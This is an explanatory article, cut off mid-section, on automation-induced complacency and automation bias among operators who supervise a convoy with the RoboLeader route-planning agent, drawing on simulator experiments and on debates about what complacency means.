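# Automation-Induced Complacency in Supervising Several Vehicles with a Route-Planning Agent

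## Supervising a convoy with a route-planning agent

Automation-induced complacency occurs when the person in charge of an automated system monitors it less closely than the situation warrants, so its errors can go unnoticed. It is a particular concern in supervisory control, where an operator directs and monitors automated vehicles instead of steering them by hand. The operator approves a plan, watches the vehicles carry it out and steps in when the plan no longer fits. An operator with several vehicles to watch often has software to help, and must monitor that software too.

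*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two simulator experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory in which an operator supervises a military convoy of three vehicles. The operator rides in a manned ground vehicle, accompanied by an unmanned ground vehicle and an unmanned aircraft, and the convoy follows a planned route through a town. When it nears a hazard, such as a roadblock, a sniper or dense fog, a software agent named RoboLeader suggests a detour, and the operator either accepts it or keeps the convoy on its original route. Some of the suggested detours are wrong, and the experiments test whether operators notice.

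The experiments first appeared in Wright's (2016) doctoral dissertation, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, which traces the operator's job back to early machines that took over tedious labour and turned the labourer into an occasional supervisor. As machines have grown more autonomous, the role has shifted again, towards a kind of administration in which one person oversees several systems and seldom runs any of them directly.

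### Why an agent sits between operator and vehicles

Giving each vehicle its orders separately strains an operator's attention. *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010), an early report on the agent, cites earlier work in which people controlling several robots lost track of the situation because they had to keep switching between machines and were swamped by the robots' requests for help. One review it draws on put the limit for a single operator somewhere between four robots and nine or more, depending on how autonomous the robots are and how demanding the surroundings are. The same review argued that for large teams, automating navigation would help more than improving automatic target recognition, which is the reasoning behind an agent that plans routes.

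With RoboLeader, the operator deals with one agent, which sends detailed commands to the robots. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe it as an intermediate supervisor that monitors the vehicles below it and proposes changes when something unexpected happens, while a human supervises it. In the 2010 trial, 30 people searched for insurgents and bombs with a team of four or eight robots. Those who had RoboLeader finished their missions about 13% faster than those without it, but they found no more targets. Operators with eight robots found fewer targets than operators with four and reported a heavier workload.

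A convoy of three vehicles is below the range where the review placed the limit. The operator's workload in the convoy task therefore comes less from the number of vehicles than from the other tasks the operator has to do at the same time.

Chen and colleagues argue against letting the agent decide alone because an operator may have goals that nobody programmed into the robots, and events on a battlefield can force a change of plan. Barnes and colleagues add that the agent may have precise algorithms for a narrow technical problem, while the human knows more about political consequences and shifting objectives. They consider automation well suited to filtering information, but think that choosing an action with serious consequences usually calls for human oversight. They also concede that it may not be practical to have a human agree to every decision in a fast-changing situation.

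The 2010 version of RoboLeader planned a detour in a fixed sequence:

1. It compared each vehicle's route with the areas on its map that counted as blocked or hostile.
2. Where a route crossed such an area, it picked a start point and an end point on passable ground outside it.
3. A path generator derived from A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, drew a new segment between the two points. The segment hugged the edge of the area, so as to save as much of the original route as possible.
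4. The software spliced the segment into the old route and sent the result to the operator's screen for approval or modification.

Each of these steps relies on the hazard map being accurate. If soldiers removed a roadblock an hour ago but the map still shows it, the algorithm will plan a good detour that the convoy doesn't need. An operator with more recent news is best placed to catch the mistake.

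### From advice to independent action

Agents differ in how much they may do without permission. Wright and colleagues describe these differences with a ten-level scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, paraphrased here:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
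| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a fixed time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything, acts and ignores the human |

The convoy task belongs at Level 5 because RoboLeader suggests a detour and, if the operator agrees, takes the convoy along it. At Level 4, RoboLeader would only suggest the detour, and the operator would have to carry it out. At Level 6, the change would go ahead unless the operator stopped it in time, so an operator who was busy elsewhere would get the detour by default.

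In the convoy experiments, by contrast, the vehicles stay on the original road if the operator does not respond. They take a wrong detour only if the operator approves it, so this error cannot be explained by an operator never looking at the agent's message.

The 2000 model separates four stages of work (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), and a designer can set a different level of automation for each. RoboLeader collects reports and works out a path without asking anyone, but it shares the choice of route with the operator. Level 5 describes only that choice. Wright kept the agent at this intermediate level throughout so that differences between groups of operators would reflect the information they had, not a change in the agent's authority.

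### The missions

Sixty people completed each experiment. They were students and local residents from a University of Central Florida participant pool, with an average age of about 21. Training took around an hour and a half. Before the missions, the researchers tested each participant on recalling every map icon and its meaning and on performing every task without help. They dismissed anyone who still scored below 90% after reviewing the material, so not knowing the symbols is unlikely to explain what operators did later.

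Each person then supervised three missions of about 30 minutes, each along a different route through the same simulated town, in an order that varied by person. RoboLeader made six suggestions per mission. Four were right and two were wrong, so the agent was about 66% reliable. Both experiments used this procedure but differed in the information they gave people. In the first, map icons showed hazards only on the planned route, while in the second they also showed hazards on the suggested detour. Within each experiment, three groups of 20 saw different versions of the agent's messages, ranging from a suggestion alone to one with a reason and the age of the information behind it.

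The operator's screen had seven windows. One held the map, one RoboLeader's messages and one the messages from command, and the other four showed camera pictures from the vehicles, including views ahead of and behind the operator's own. Several duties ran side by side:

- **Following the map.** Icons marked possible trouble: a congested area or roadblock, gunfire, a possible bomb, a communications dead zone or dense fog.
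- **Reading messages from command.** Each mission brought 12 updates about conditions in the area, two of which meant that the operator should refuse a detour. Orders for other units ran through the same window as deliberate noise. Counting both command and RoboLeader, a message arrived roughly every 30 seconds.
- **Looking for threats.** The operator watched the camera pictures and clicked on hostile figures among civilians and friendly soldiers. A shutter sound confirmed the click, but nothing told the operator whether the figure was in fact hostile.
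- **Answering questions.** Command put 18 questions to the operator in each mission, as a test of situation awareness.

When RoboLeader suggested a detour, the operator had 15 seconds to acknowledge it by clicking a button. If the time ran out, the convoy continued on its original route. If the operator acknowledged the suggestion, the simulation paused until they accepted or rejected it. The operator could therefore decide without time pressure, which would not be possible in a real convoy. The operator was busiest before the pause, when they had to notice the one report that settled the decision among camera pictures, questions and other units' orders.

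### Situation awareness

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. Mica Endsley set out this three-part definition in work published in 1988 and 1995. Researchers still argue over the concept, and Wright discusses two rival accounts. One locates awareness in a person's continuing reflection on events, and the other in the interaction between the person and the surroundings. Endsley's definition is practical because experimenters can question people about each part separately, and the convoy missions included six questions on each part.

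The perception questions were about the scenery, such as how many dump trucks the convoy had passed or who was standing beside one. To test understanding, command asked why the convoy was on its current route, and the operator ticked the hazards it was avoiding or answered that the way was clear. For projection, the operator rated how safe the current route would be on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely unsafe. This question came immediately after every decision point, and the question about the reason for the route followed shortly afterwards.

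The three kinds of question differ greatly in how relevant they are to the route decision. Someone could count every dump truck correctly and still have missed command's report that a road had reopened. The question about reasons is much more relevant, because answering it correctly requires combining the map with the messages.

### One wrong suggestion, step by step

The scripts in Wright's dissertation provide an example. At the third decision point of the first mission, a map icon marks a congested area or roadblock on the planned road. Just after the operator answers a question about the surroundings, all units receive the message "Crowd dispersed All Clear Sector C9", which means the hazard is gone. RoboLeader still recommends changing the route to avoid the congestion. The operator should reject the suggestion and keep the convoy on its planned route.

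The operator can realistically have newer information than RoboLeader, because the agent depends on reports from various sources and has only a partial view of its surroundings. Wright gives this as the reason for letting the operator overrule the agent.

At the first decision point of the same mission, the icon again marks a congested area or roadblock, but this time command has reported an accident in sector D9, and the detour is right. In all three versions of the display in the first experiment, RoboLeader's message at this point is word for word the same as its message at the third. An operator could tell which of the two suggestions to trust only from command's messages in the window below.

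Catching the mission's other wrong suggestion appears, from the script, to depend more on memory. Soon after the fourth decision, command announces that communications are back in sector B6. The operator then gets a question about the reasons for the current route before RoboLeader proposes a detour around a communications dead zone. To recognize the mistake, the operator has to remember the announcement despite the interruption.

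### Four possible outcomes

Each decision falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the suggestion was right or wrong and whether the operator accepted or rejected it. The table shows totals for all three missions.

| | Suggestion is right (12) | Suggestion is wrong (6) |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator accepts** | Correct acceptance | Incorrect acceptance |
| **Operator rejects** | Incorrect rejection | Correct rejection |

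At the first decision point, taking the detour round the accident is a correct acceptance, and driving on towards it is an incorrect rejection. At the third, where the crowd has dispersed, taking the detour is an incorrect acceptance, and staying on the road is a correct rejection.

An incorrect rejection sends the convoy into a hazard that it could have avoided, while an incorrect acceptance in the first experiment took it off a clear road for no reason. The researchers told operators that the suggested path was at least as safe as the original, so as far as they knew, accepting it added no danger, which gave them some grounds for accepting when in doubt.

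Wright and colleagues gave one point for each correct acceptance or rejection, up to a maximum of 18. An operator who rejected every suggestion would score 6. One who accepted every suggestion without reading a single message would score 12, but so would one who checked them all, wrongly accepted three and wrongly rejected three. The researchers therefore also counted the two errors separately. They used incorrect acceptances (0 to 6) as their main sign of complacent behaviour, and incorrect rejections (0 to 12) as a sign of distrust or poor situation awareness.

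## What counts as complacency

An incorrect acceptance in the convoy task shows that an operator took a bad detour, but it doesn't show why. Calling the operator complacent supplies a reason: they checked too little. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, note that definitions of complacency vary but generally agree on three parts:

1. A person is monitoring an automated system.
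2. The person monitors it less often than is optimal, or less than some standard requires.
3. Performance suffers as a result, because the person misses a failure, acts on a bad output or responds late.

The second part makes complacency relative. Glancing at the map every minute might be enough with one agent and far too little with another, so we can't call an operator complacent without some idea of how much checking the situation required.

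The third part raises a different problem. Suppose a convoy operator ignores every message from command for a whole mission, and RoboLeader happens to be right each time. On a strict reading, this operator is not complacent because nothing went wrong, even though the same behaviour would have let a wrong detour through. It seems more sensible to call the operator complacent and lucky, and to require only that errors could have passed unnoticed.

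Older definitions described complacency as a state of mind. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has long used complacency as a category for sorting reports of flight incidents. Its 1976 coding manual described it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The three-part definition refers to behaviour and its consequences, which are easier for an experimenter to observe.

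### The founding experiment

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people took part in two experiments on a computer flight simulation, doing two tasks by hand while automation handled a third. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described in detail an experiment with 24 adults that appears to be the first of the two.

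Participants manually tracked a target, using a joystick to keep it in the centre of a window, and managed fuel by switching pumps on and off. The automated task was watching four meters with moving pointers. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from its normal position. Usually the automation detected the fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the stray pointer and press the right key.

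The researchers varied how reliable the automation was:

- **Constant reliability.** For half of this group the automation caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (87.5%). For the other half it caught 9 (56.25%).
- **Variable reliability.** The automation alternated between these two rates every ten minutes.

The researchers expected people to settle early on a fixed opinion of automation whose reliability never changed, and therefore stop watching it closely. The results fitted this prediction. The groups did not differ significantly in the first of the 12 blocks, but in each of the others the variable-reliability group caught significantly more of the automation's failures. After the fourth block its detection rate was above 80%, while the constant-reliability group's remained low. When the researchers shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability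 group improved but still did not catch up.

Both groups had detected faults well when they did the task by hand, so lack of skill does not explain the gap. The groups also did not differ significantly on the tracking and fuel tasks, so the people who missed more failures do not seem to have done better there in exchange. In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues tested detection with the meters as the only task. Detection was then very efficient and no longer depended on whether reliability was constant or variable, so the failures themselves were easy enough to see.

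In Merritt and colleagues' summary of the finding, complacency was greatest when reliability was high and constant. In the 24-person experiment, however, the high- and low-reliability halves of the constant-reliability group did not differ significantly, so that experiment supports only the "constant" part. With so few people in each half, it could easily have missed a real difference.

The instructions also make it harder to say how closely anyone should have been watching the meters. The researchers told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the meters would be automated, but also told them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed. Someone who neglected the meters was therefore partly following instructions. The groups had the same instructions, so this cannot explain the difference between them.

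### Missed failures and bad advice

A participant at the meters erred by doing nothing while the green light stayed on, whereas a convoy operator errs by approving a detour. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical analysis, calls the first an omission error and the second a commission error, using terms from a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues.

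An **error of omission** is failing to act because the automation gave no prompt, even though other evidence showed that action was needed. For instance, a pilot using autopilot misses a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter reading no longer matches the flight plan. An **error of commission** is acting on an incorrect prompt when other available information contradicts it. In a 1992 simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, an automated checklist prompted pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

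Researchers also have a pair of terms for the behaviour behind these errors, which is often perfectly sensible. **Reliance** means not acting while the automation is silent, and **compliance** means acting on its advice. Too much reliance leads to errors of omission, and too much compliance leads to errors of commission. (In the phrase "appropriate reliance" the word has a broader sense and covers the use of advice as well.)

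The 1993 experiment therefore tested reliance, while the convoy experiments tested compliance. All 18 scored convoy decisions began with a suggestion from RoboLeader, so the scores don't cover hazards that the agent failed to mention. The suggestion also told the operator that a decision was due, whereas the meter failures came unannounced. Someone might stop scanning instruments that give no alerts and still examine every suggestion carefully. The meter results are a reason to suspect that convoy operators check too little, but they can't establish it.

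The two situations are more closely related than the terms suggest, because a convoy operator who approves a wrong detour may have made the decisive mistake earlier, by not reading command's message when it arrived.

### Automation bias

Complacency concerns how much a person checks, whereas automation bias means giving automated advice more weight in a decision than the available evidence justifies. Researchers often conflate the two. For example, Mosier and colleagues' definition of automation bias covers errors that people make when they use automated prompts instead of searching carefully for information, but complacent operators also skip that search.

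Jovchevski and colleagues address the overlap between complacency and automation bias by dividing automation bias into weak and strong forms. In the weak form, a person follows the automation without checking readily accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person knows about the contrary evidence and follows the automation anyway. They think the weak form resembles complacency and suggests negligence. The strong form is deference, in which the person treats the system as a higher authority than the other evidence.

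One of the paper's examples comes from the 2003 Iraq War, when the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had accepted the system's threat classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. Since the operators already had reason to doubt the system, it is not clear that more checking would have helped.

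On this account, a person shows automation bias only if evidence against the automation was available. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction may be biased if the instruments show a discrepancy, but not if nothing in the cockpit contradicts the instruction. In the first convoy experiment, command's all-clear messages provided such evidence.

Operators are complacent when they check too little, whether or not checking would have given them a reason to reject a recommendation from RoboLeader, the route-planning agent. For example, an operator who has stopped reading command's messages is complacent even during a stretch when none of them contradicts RoboLeader. Weak automation bias is narrower than complacency because it includes only decisions where the operator checked too little and checking would have revealed a reason to refuse.

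### Other explanations for the same error

Complacency differs from trust in being a way of behaving rather than an attitude. People who trust a system more will probably monitor it less, but Merritt and colleagues point out that other tasks can draw attention away from automation even when trust is low. A person can also trust an agent and still check it on schedule. Parasuraman and Manzey explained complacency mainly through the allocation of attention in their 2010 review, but they regarded both complacency and automation bias as responses to overtrust. Even on that view, trust is a cause of complacency, so a questionnaire about trust does not measure complacency itself.

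Fatigue should impair an operator's work generally, including tasks without automation. A tired convoy operator would probably miss hostile figures in the camera pictures as well as messages about the route. In the 1992 experiment, both groups worked through the same number of blocks, so tiredness alone poorly explains why one group missed more failures.

Overload is harder to separate from complacency, because complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for attention. Merritt and colleagues describe complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual ones, which they acknowledge may be rational. Insufficient checking counts as complacency only if the operator could have checked more without neglecting something at least as important; otherwise, the workload is at fault.

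Jovchevski and colleagues similarly do not count errors that people make under an unreasonable workload as automation bias. They apply this distinction to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to produce lists of potential targets during the Gaza war. Evidence suggests that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on a target before approving it, and some observers have called this automation bias. To the extent that the analysts had no time to verify anything, Jovchevski and colleagues instead consider it wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, which puts responsibility on more than the analyst who approved the target.

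Loss of situation awareness means that the operator doesn't know or understand what is happening. Complacency can cause this, but so can an unclear or missing report. An operator who checks thoroughly can still draw the wrong conclusion, which is an ordinary error of judgement.

### Three operators, one wrong detour

The convoy's third decision point is a good test of these distinctions. RoboLeader recommends a detour there, despite command's message that the crowd in sector C9 has dispersed. Three hypothetical operators, Adams, Brook and Cole, all accept the detour.

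**Adams** never reads the message. If Adams had a reasonable opportunity to read it, this is complacency, and also weak automation bias. The message competes with the operator's other duties, so an operator who was dealing with something more urgent at that moment might have a good excuse, but one who had stopped checking the message window several minutes earlier would not.

Brook reads the message but misplaces sector C9 on the map and wrongly concludes that the crowd ahead is still there. Because Brook checked the relevant source, this is an error of judgement, and telling Brook to be more vigilant would not fix it. Clearer sector labels might help.

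Cole reads the message, understands that the road is clear, and accepts the detour anyway, assuming that RoboLeader has a good reason for it. Cole monitored adequately, so this is not complacency in the sense of checking too little. It is strong automation bias if Cole accepted the detour out of deference to the agent. If Cole instead relied on the researchers' word that a detour would be no less safe, the decision might be poor without being deference to the agent.

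Wright and colleagues would record one incorrect acceptance for each of them. To tell them apart, a researcher would need other evidence, such as the following:

| | Did they look at the message? | What do they believe about C9? | What would they do with the same message and no advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adams** | No | That the crowd is still there | Depends on whether they then read it |
| **Brook** | Yes | That the all-clear applies elsewhere | Probably avoid the area |
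| **Cole** | Yes | That the road is clear | Stay on the road |

None of this evidence is perfect. An eye tracker can show that Brook's gaze rested on the message, but not that Brook understood it. Asking about C9 before the decision might prompt Adams to look, and asking afterwards gives Cole a chance to invent a better reason. The test without advice requires repeated trials, because someone who has already made a decision can't come to it fresh again.

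Command already asks about the reason for the current route, but that question is only a partial substitute. Adams and Brook would both answer that the convoy is avoiding congestion. Cole might well say the same, because that was the reason for RoboLeader's suggestion.

### Does complacency explain anything?

If "complacent" only means that an operator missed an error they should have caught, it cannot also explain why they missed it. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, made complacency their main example of this problem. A folk model, in their sense, is an everyday idea that passes for a scientific explanation. They made three charges against such models:

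- They replace one label with another, when they should break a large idea down into specific things that researchers can measure.
- No evidence can prove them false.
- People stretch them to situations that they were never meant to cover.

Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers pay less attention to uncertain, inferred states of mind and more to characteristics of performance.

Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, later made the same complaint about Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model. Following an earlier critic, John Flach, Dekker described circular reasoning in which someone lost situation awareness because they were complacent, and the evidence of their complacency was that they lost situation awareness. US accident investigators used both ideas to explain why an airline crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in an accident that killed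 49 people. Dekker is partly concerned about blame, and argues that in court such terms can turn a gap in someone's knowledge into evidence of negligence.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to Dekker and Hollnagel that a large body of experiments supports the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, supplemented by computational models. They also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance and that evidence can falsify claims about them.

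The same defence can work for complacency, but only if researchers measure monitoring separately from the errors it is supposed to explain. Merritt and colleagues, who are trying to measure a tendency towards complacency, concede that inferring it from errors alone is somewhat circular.

The objection partly applies to the founding experiment too. The experimenters recorded which failures people detected and inferred complacency from poor detection. Their prediction could have failed, because the constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups might have performed equally well. But one can report the whole result without mentioning complacency, by saying that people who had other tasks to do caught fewer failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant. This is close to the kind of description that Dekker and Hollnagel recommended.

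A separate experiment in the 1992 report was an early attempt to measure monitoring more directly. Parasuraman and colleagues planted small deviations in tasks the software was performing, such as a slow drift of the tracking target, and asked participants afterwards which ones they had noticed. Participants reported 50% of the deviations in tracking, 40% in the meter task and 25% in fuel management. They didn't have to correct the deviations, so their answers give some indication of how well they supervised the software, separate from their task performance, although the answers also depend on memory.

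Eye tracking records monitoring more directly. Merritt and colleagues cite a study in which operators who missed automation errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process, and two other studies with similar results. These findings give complacency some meaning beyond missing errors, because the operators who missed them could have looked just as often as everyone else. Insufficient looking would then have been the wrong explanation.

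Gaze is still an incomplete measure. Merritt and colleagues also cite two failed attempts to eliminate complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen. They conclude that complacency depends on where people direct their attention, not just where they look. That is plausible, but it partly revives the critics' objection. If a researcher can attribute every missed error to inattention, whatever the eye tracker shows, the claim is again impossible to disprove.

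## Why operators accept reroutes they should reject

An operator may approve a wrong detour because they were busy with another task when the evidence against it arrived. Researchers have also proposed that operators trust the agent too much after a run of correct suggestions, that they often have too little information to justify overruling it, that they defer to it when the information is ambiguous, and that seeing its plan makes them consider fewer alternatives. Several of these explanations can apply to one decision, but they lead to different predictions, so experiments can help distinguish them.

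### Attention drawn to other tasks

A convoy operator with too much to do can reasonably spend less time checking the route, because RoboLeader already seems to be handling it. The operator may then miss command's report that a road has reopened, and so have no reason to reject the detour.

If this explanation is right, operators will accept more wrong detours as their other tasks get harder, and few or none when routing is their only task. They will spend less time looking at the sources that could contradict the agent. The extra attention will improve their performance on the other tasks, whereas tiredness or boredom would worsen performance on every task.

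### Trust built by correct suggestions

Suppose an operator checks RoboLeader's first few suggestions and finds them all correct. Each success makes the next check seem less worthwhile, until the operator starts accepting suggestions because the agent has been right so far. This could happen even to an operator with no other tasks. If this explanation is right, operators will be more likely to accept a wrong suggestion after a long run of correct ones than after a short run, and they will check more carefully after noticing a mistake.

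RoboLeader makes two wrong suggestions in the first convoy mission, its third and its fifth. An operator who accepts the third has seen only two correct suggestions in that mission, so any excessive trust must come mostly from something other than RoboLeader's record, such as a general faith in software. By the third mission the record is longer, but it includes four mistakes, and an operator who noticed them should have become more careful.

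### Parasuraman and Manzey's model

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review combined attention and trust in a single model. It describes a sequence that can repeat many times during a period of work:

1. Features of the automation, such as its reliability and how much it does, combine with the person's attitudes to produce a tendency to monitor too little. The model calls this tendency complacency potential.
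2. Circumstances, including the load from other tasks and the operator's motivation or fatigue, influence whether the tendency affects behaviour. When it does, the operator looks at fewer of the relevant sources, or looks at them without properly taking them in.
3. The operator's situation awareness declines for the part of the work that the automation handles.
4. If the automation is right, nothing bad happens. If it is wrong, the operator may miss the failure or follow the bad advice.

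If the operator checks less and nothing goes wrong, the tendency in the first step grows, and they check even less the next time. A failure the operator notices weakens it. The early meter-monitoring experiment fits this sequence, because the group with constant reliability fell behind only after the first ten minutes.

The feedback loop should be strongest with very reliable automation. Someone who blindly accepts 20 suggestions from an agent that is right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of seeing no errors. With an agent that is right two times in three, as RoboLeader was, the chance of seeing no errors in just five suggestions would be about 13% if the errors came at random.

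That calculation assumes operators find out about the errors. An operator in the first convoy experiment who missed an all-clear message would have had little reason to think the detour was unnecessary, so even a poor agent could seem to have a good record. In a real convoy, a wrongly refused detour would be easier to notice because the vehicles would drive into the hazard. Operators who learned only from visible consequences might therefore learn to accept more detours.

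The model includes so many influences that it can be made to fit almost any missed failure afterwards. It also predicts that checking declines during an uneventful period, before the operator misses anything, and this claim is easier to disprove. Testing it requires measuring checking repeatedly during the mission, because an error count at the end can't show whether checking declined before the first miss.

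### More automation in the same convoy

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, used an earlier version of the convoy task to study what happens when RoboLeader takes over more of the work. Thirty people with an average age of about 25 each supervised three missions, one at each level of automation:

- **Manual.** The operator kept the three vehicles the right distance apart by pausing and restarting them, and redrew the route when a hazard or a report required it.
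- **Semi-autonomous.** RoboLeader kept the vehicles apart, but the operator still redrew the route.
- **Fully autonomous.** RoboLeader kept the vehicles apart and suggested new routes, which the operator could accept or could reject and modify.

The name "fully autonomous" is misleading because the operator still had to approve every route change, as in the later convoy experiments. The most useful comparison here is between the semi-autonomous and fully autonomous missions, because they differ only in the route suggestions.

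In all three missions the operator also had to find armed civilians and vehicles in the camera images. The researchers tracked eye movements and measured perceived workload with the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire.

| Average per mission | Manual | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Harmless figures marked as targets | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
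| Situation awareness questions correct | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Perceived workload (0–100) | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |
| Fixations (pauses of the eye on one point) | 4,384 | 5,067 | 5,007 |
| Share of time looking at the map | 37.4% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Share of time looking at the central forward camera view | 26.3% | 36.0% | 35.8% |
| Share of time looking at the message window | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

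People detected significantly more targets with RoboLeader than without it, and reported a lower workload with each increase in automation. Situation awareness did not differ significantly, and neither did false alarms overall.

The manual mission also appeared to be the hardest on several eye measures. Pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, were largest in that mission, and people made fewer fixations. Fixations averaged 247 milliseconds in the manual mission and 235 in the fully autonomous one. Blink rates did not differ significantly overall. In the two missions with RoboLeader, blink rates and the number of fixations were almost the same, even though people rated the fully autonomous mission as easier. Wright and colleagues suggest that this rating might reflect boredom instead of a lighter workload.

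In the manual mission, operators needed the map to keep the vehicles apart. RoboLeader did that job in the semi-autonomous mission, so they could look at the map less without neglecting anything. Operators' attention does seem to move from the map to the cameras between the two missions, as the attention explanation predicts, but the change in their task could also explain this.

When RoboLeader also began suggesting routes, people spent almost the same share of time on the map and the cameras and found no more targets than before. They reported less work, but they don't seem to have put the spare effort into the camera search. These figures are averages over whole missions, so checking could still have dropped just before a route decision.

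People who scored high on a spatial orientation test detected fewer targets in the fully autonomous mission than in the semi-autonomous one. Wright and colleagues suggest complacency as a possible reason, but losing interest in the whole mission would explain the decline better. Finding targets was the operator's own job at every level of automation, so if people had been neglecting RoboLeader to concentrate on other tasks, their target detection should have improved.

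Operators rarely looked at the message window, glancing at it about four times per mission in the manual and semi-autonomous conditions and nine times in the fully autonomous one. Wright and colleagues think that busy operators relied on colour-coded information on the map instead. This worked because only two kinds of message could arrive, and they warn that more varied messages might lead to mistakes. An operator who brought the same habit to the later convoy experiments would miss command's all-clear messages and accept wrong detours.

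The 2013 experiment showed how automation affected workload and attention, but it did not measure how often people accepted wrong reroutes, so it cannot show whether those changes led to bad decisions. *Effects of automation on situation awareness in controlling robot teams* (2011), a review of several experiments, found a similar mix of benefits and drawbacks. Automating path planning helped people find targets in a search task, but the timing of their actions suggested that they had become slightly less aware of where the robots were. This fits the attention explanation better, since the loss was in the part of the job that the software had taken over.

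### Needless detours and missed hazards

A route-planning agent can suggest a detour that the convoy doesn't need, or fail to suggest one that it does. Catching hazards the agent misses takes more continuous attention than catching unneeded detours, because the operator has to watch the map even when the agent suggests nothing.

Needless detours and missed hazards should also affect trust differently. Once operators discover several needless detours, they have a reason to doubt the next suggestion. If they discover missed hazards, they have a reason to search the map themselves, but they may still think a suggestion is worth following when one appears.

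*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, a 2011 Army report by Chen, Barnes and Kenny, compares the effects of false alarms and misses. Operators managed four ground robots with help from RoboLeader, an agent whose recommendations were prone to one type of error or the other. The agent was 60% or 90% reliable, depending on the condition. The researchers also varied how cluttered the scene was. Besides looking for targets and editing routes, the operators handled communications and monitored gauges.

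The type of error affected target detection, route editing and situation awareness, all of which required people to scan the screen. Clutter also affected several measures of performance. Predicting how well people will work with an agent therefore requires knowing what kinds of mistakes it makes as well as how often it makes them.

Of these tasks, route editing is the most similar to the convoy decision, but a difference in editing could have several causes. Operators might distrust the agent, have less time to edit because they have to scan more, or have more to edit because the agent keeps missing hazards. The comparison doesn't separate trust from attention, because changing the type of error changes both the agent's track record and the work of supervising it.

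In the later convoy experiments, all of RoboLeader's scored errors were suggestions the operator should have refused. If operators' trust depends on the agent's record, those who notice these errors should become more sceptical and may start refusing good detours as well. Operators who don't notice the errors have no such reason to trust the agent less.

### Too little information, or unclear information

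Operators can also accept a wrong detour because they have no good reason to refuse it. If the map shows a roadblock and RoboLeader suggests a way round without further explanation, accepting is the more reasonable choice for an operator with no other evidence, since the agent is usually right and the detour is supposedly no less safe.

If operators accept bad reroutes because they lack information, giving them the relevant fact should reduce wrong acceptances even if their workload and attitude to the agent stay the same. It should also reduce wrong rejections, because operators who have to guess will sometimes reject a good reroute. The convoy experiments tested one version of this idea by showing some operators the reason for each suggestion.

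Deference is different because the operator has the relevant information but isn't sure how to interpret it. For example, the agent's report of a roadblock may be several minutes old, while the operator has a newer message that traffic is moving "near" the same sector. The operator could conclude that the road has probably reopened, but might instead assume that the agent has taken the message into account and accept its recommendation.

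If operators accept bad reroutes because they defer to the agent, extra information could make their decisions worse by giving them more to interpret without making clear which source to believe. Errors should also be most common where the evidence conflicts, and the same operator should read the evidence differently when the agent makes no suggestion. That difference would not appear if the operator simply lacked the evidence.

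Both problems can occur while the operator is still monitoring. Wright and colleagues note in their 2013 report that no level of automation seems to prevent people from acting on wrong advice, because factors other than complacency also cause these errors. Changing how much an agent does may not help an operator who can't tell whether its advice is right.

### An agent's plan as the starting point

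An operator who starts with the agent's plan may only check whether it looks acceptable, instead of working out which routes are possible, as they would have to without a plan. This can save time, but it can also keep the operator from noticing a better route or a weakness in the suggested one.

The best evidence for this comes from aviation. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights around bad weather. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience. Ten used each of three versions of a planning tool:

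- **Sketching only.** The pilot drew a route on a map by choosing points along it, and the computer calculated fuel, arrival time and suitable altitudes.
- **Suggestions on request.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route that met them.
- **Automatic suggestions.** The tool had all the same functions, but the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

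Everyone had access to the same weather data and worked through the same four cases in the same order.

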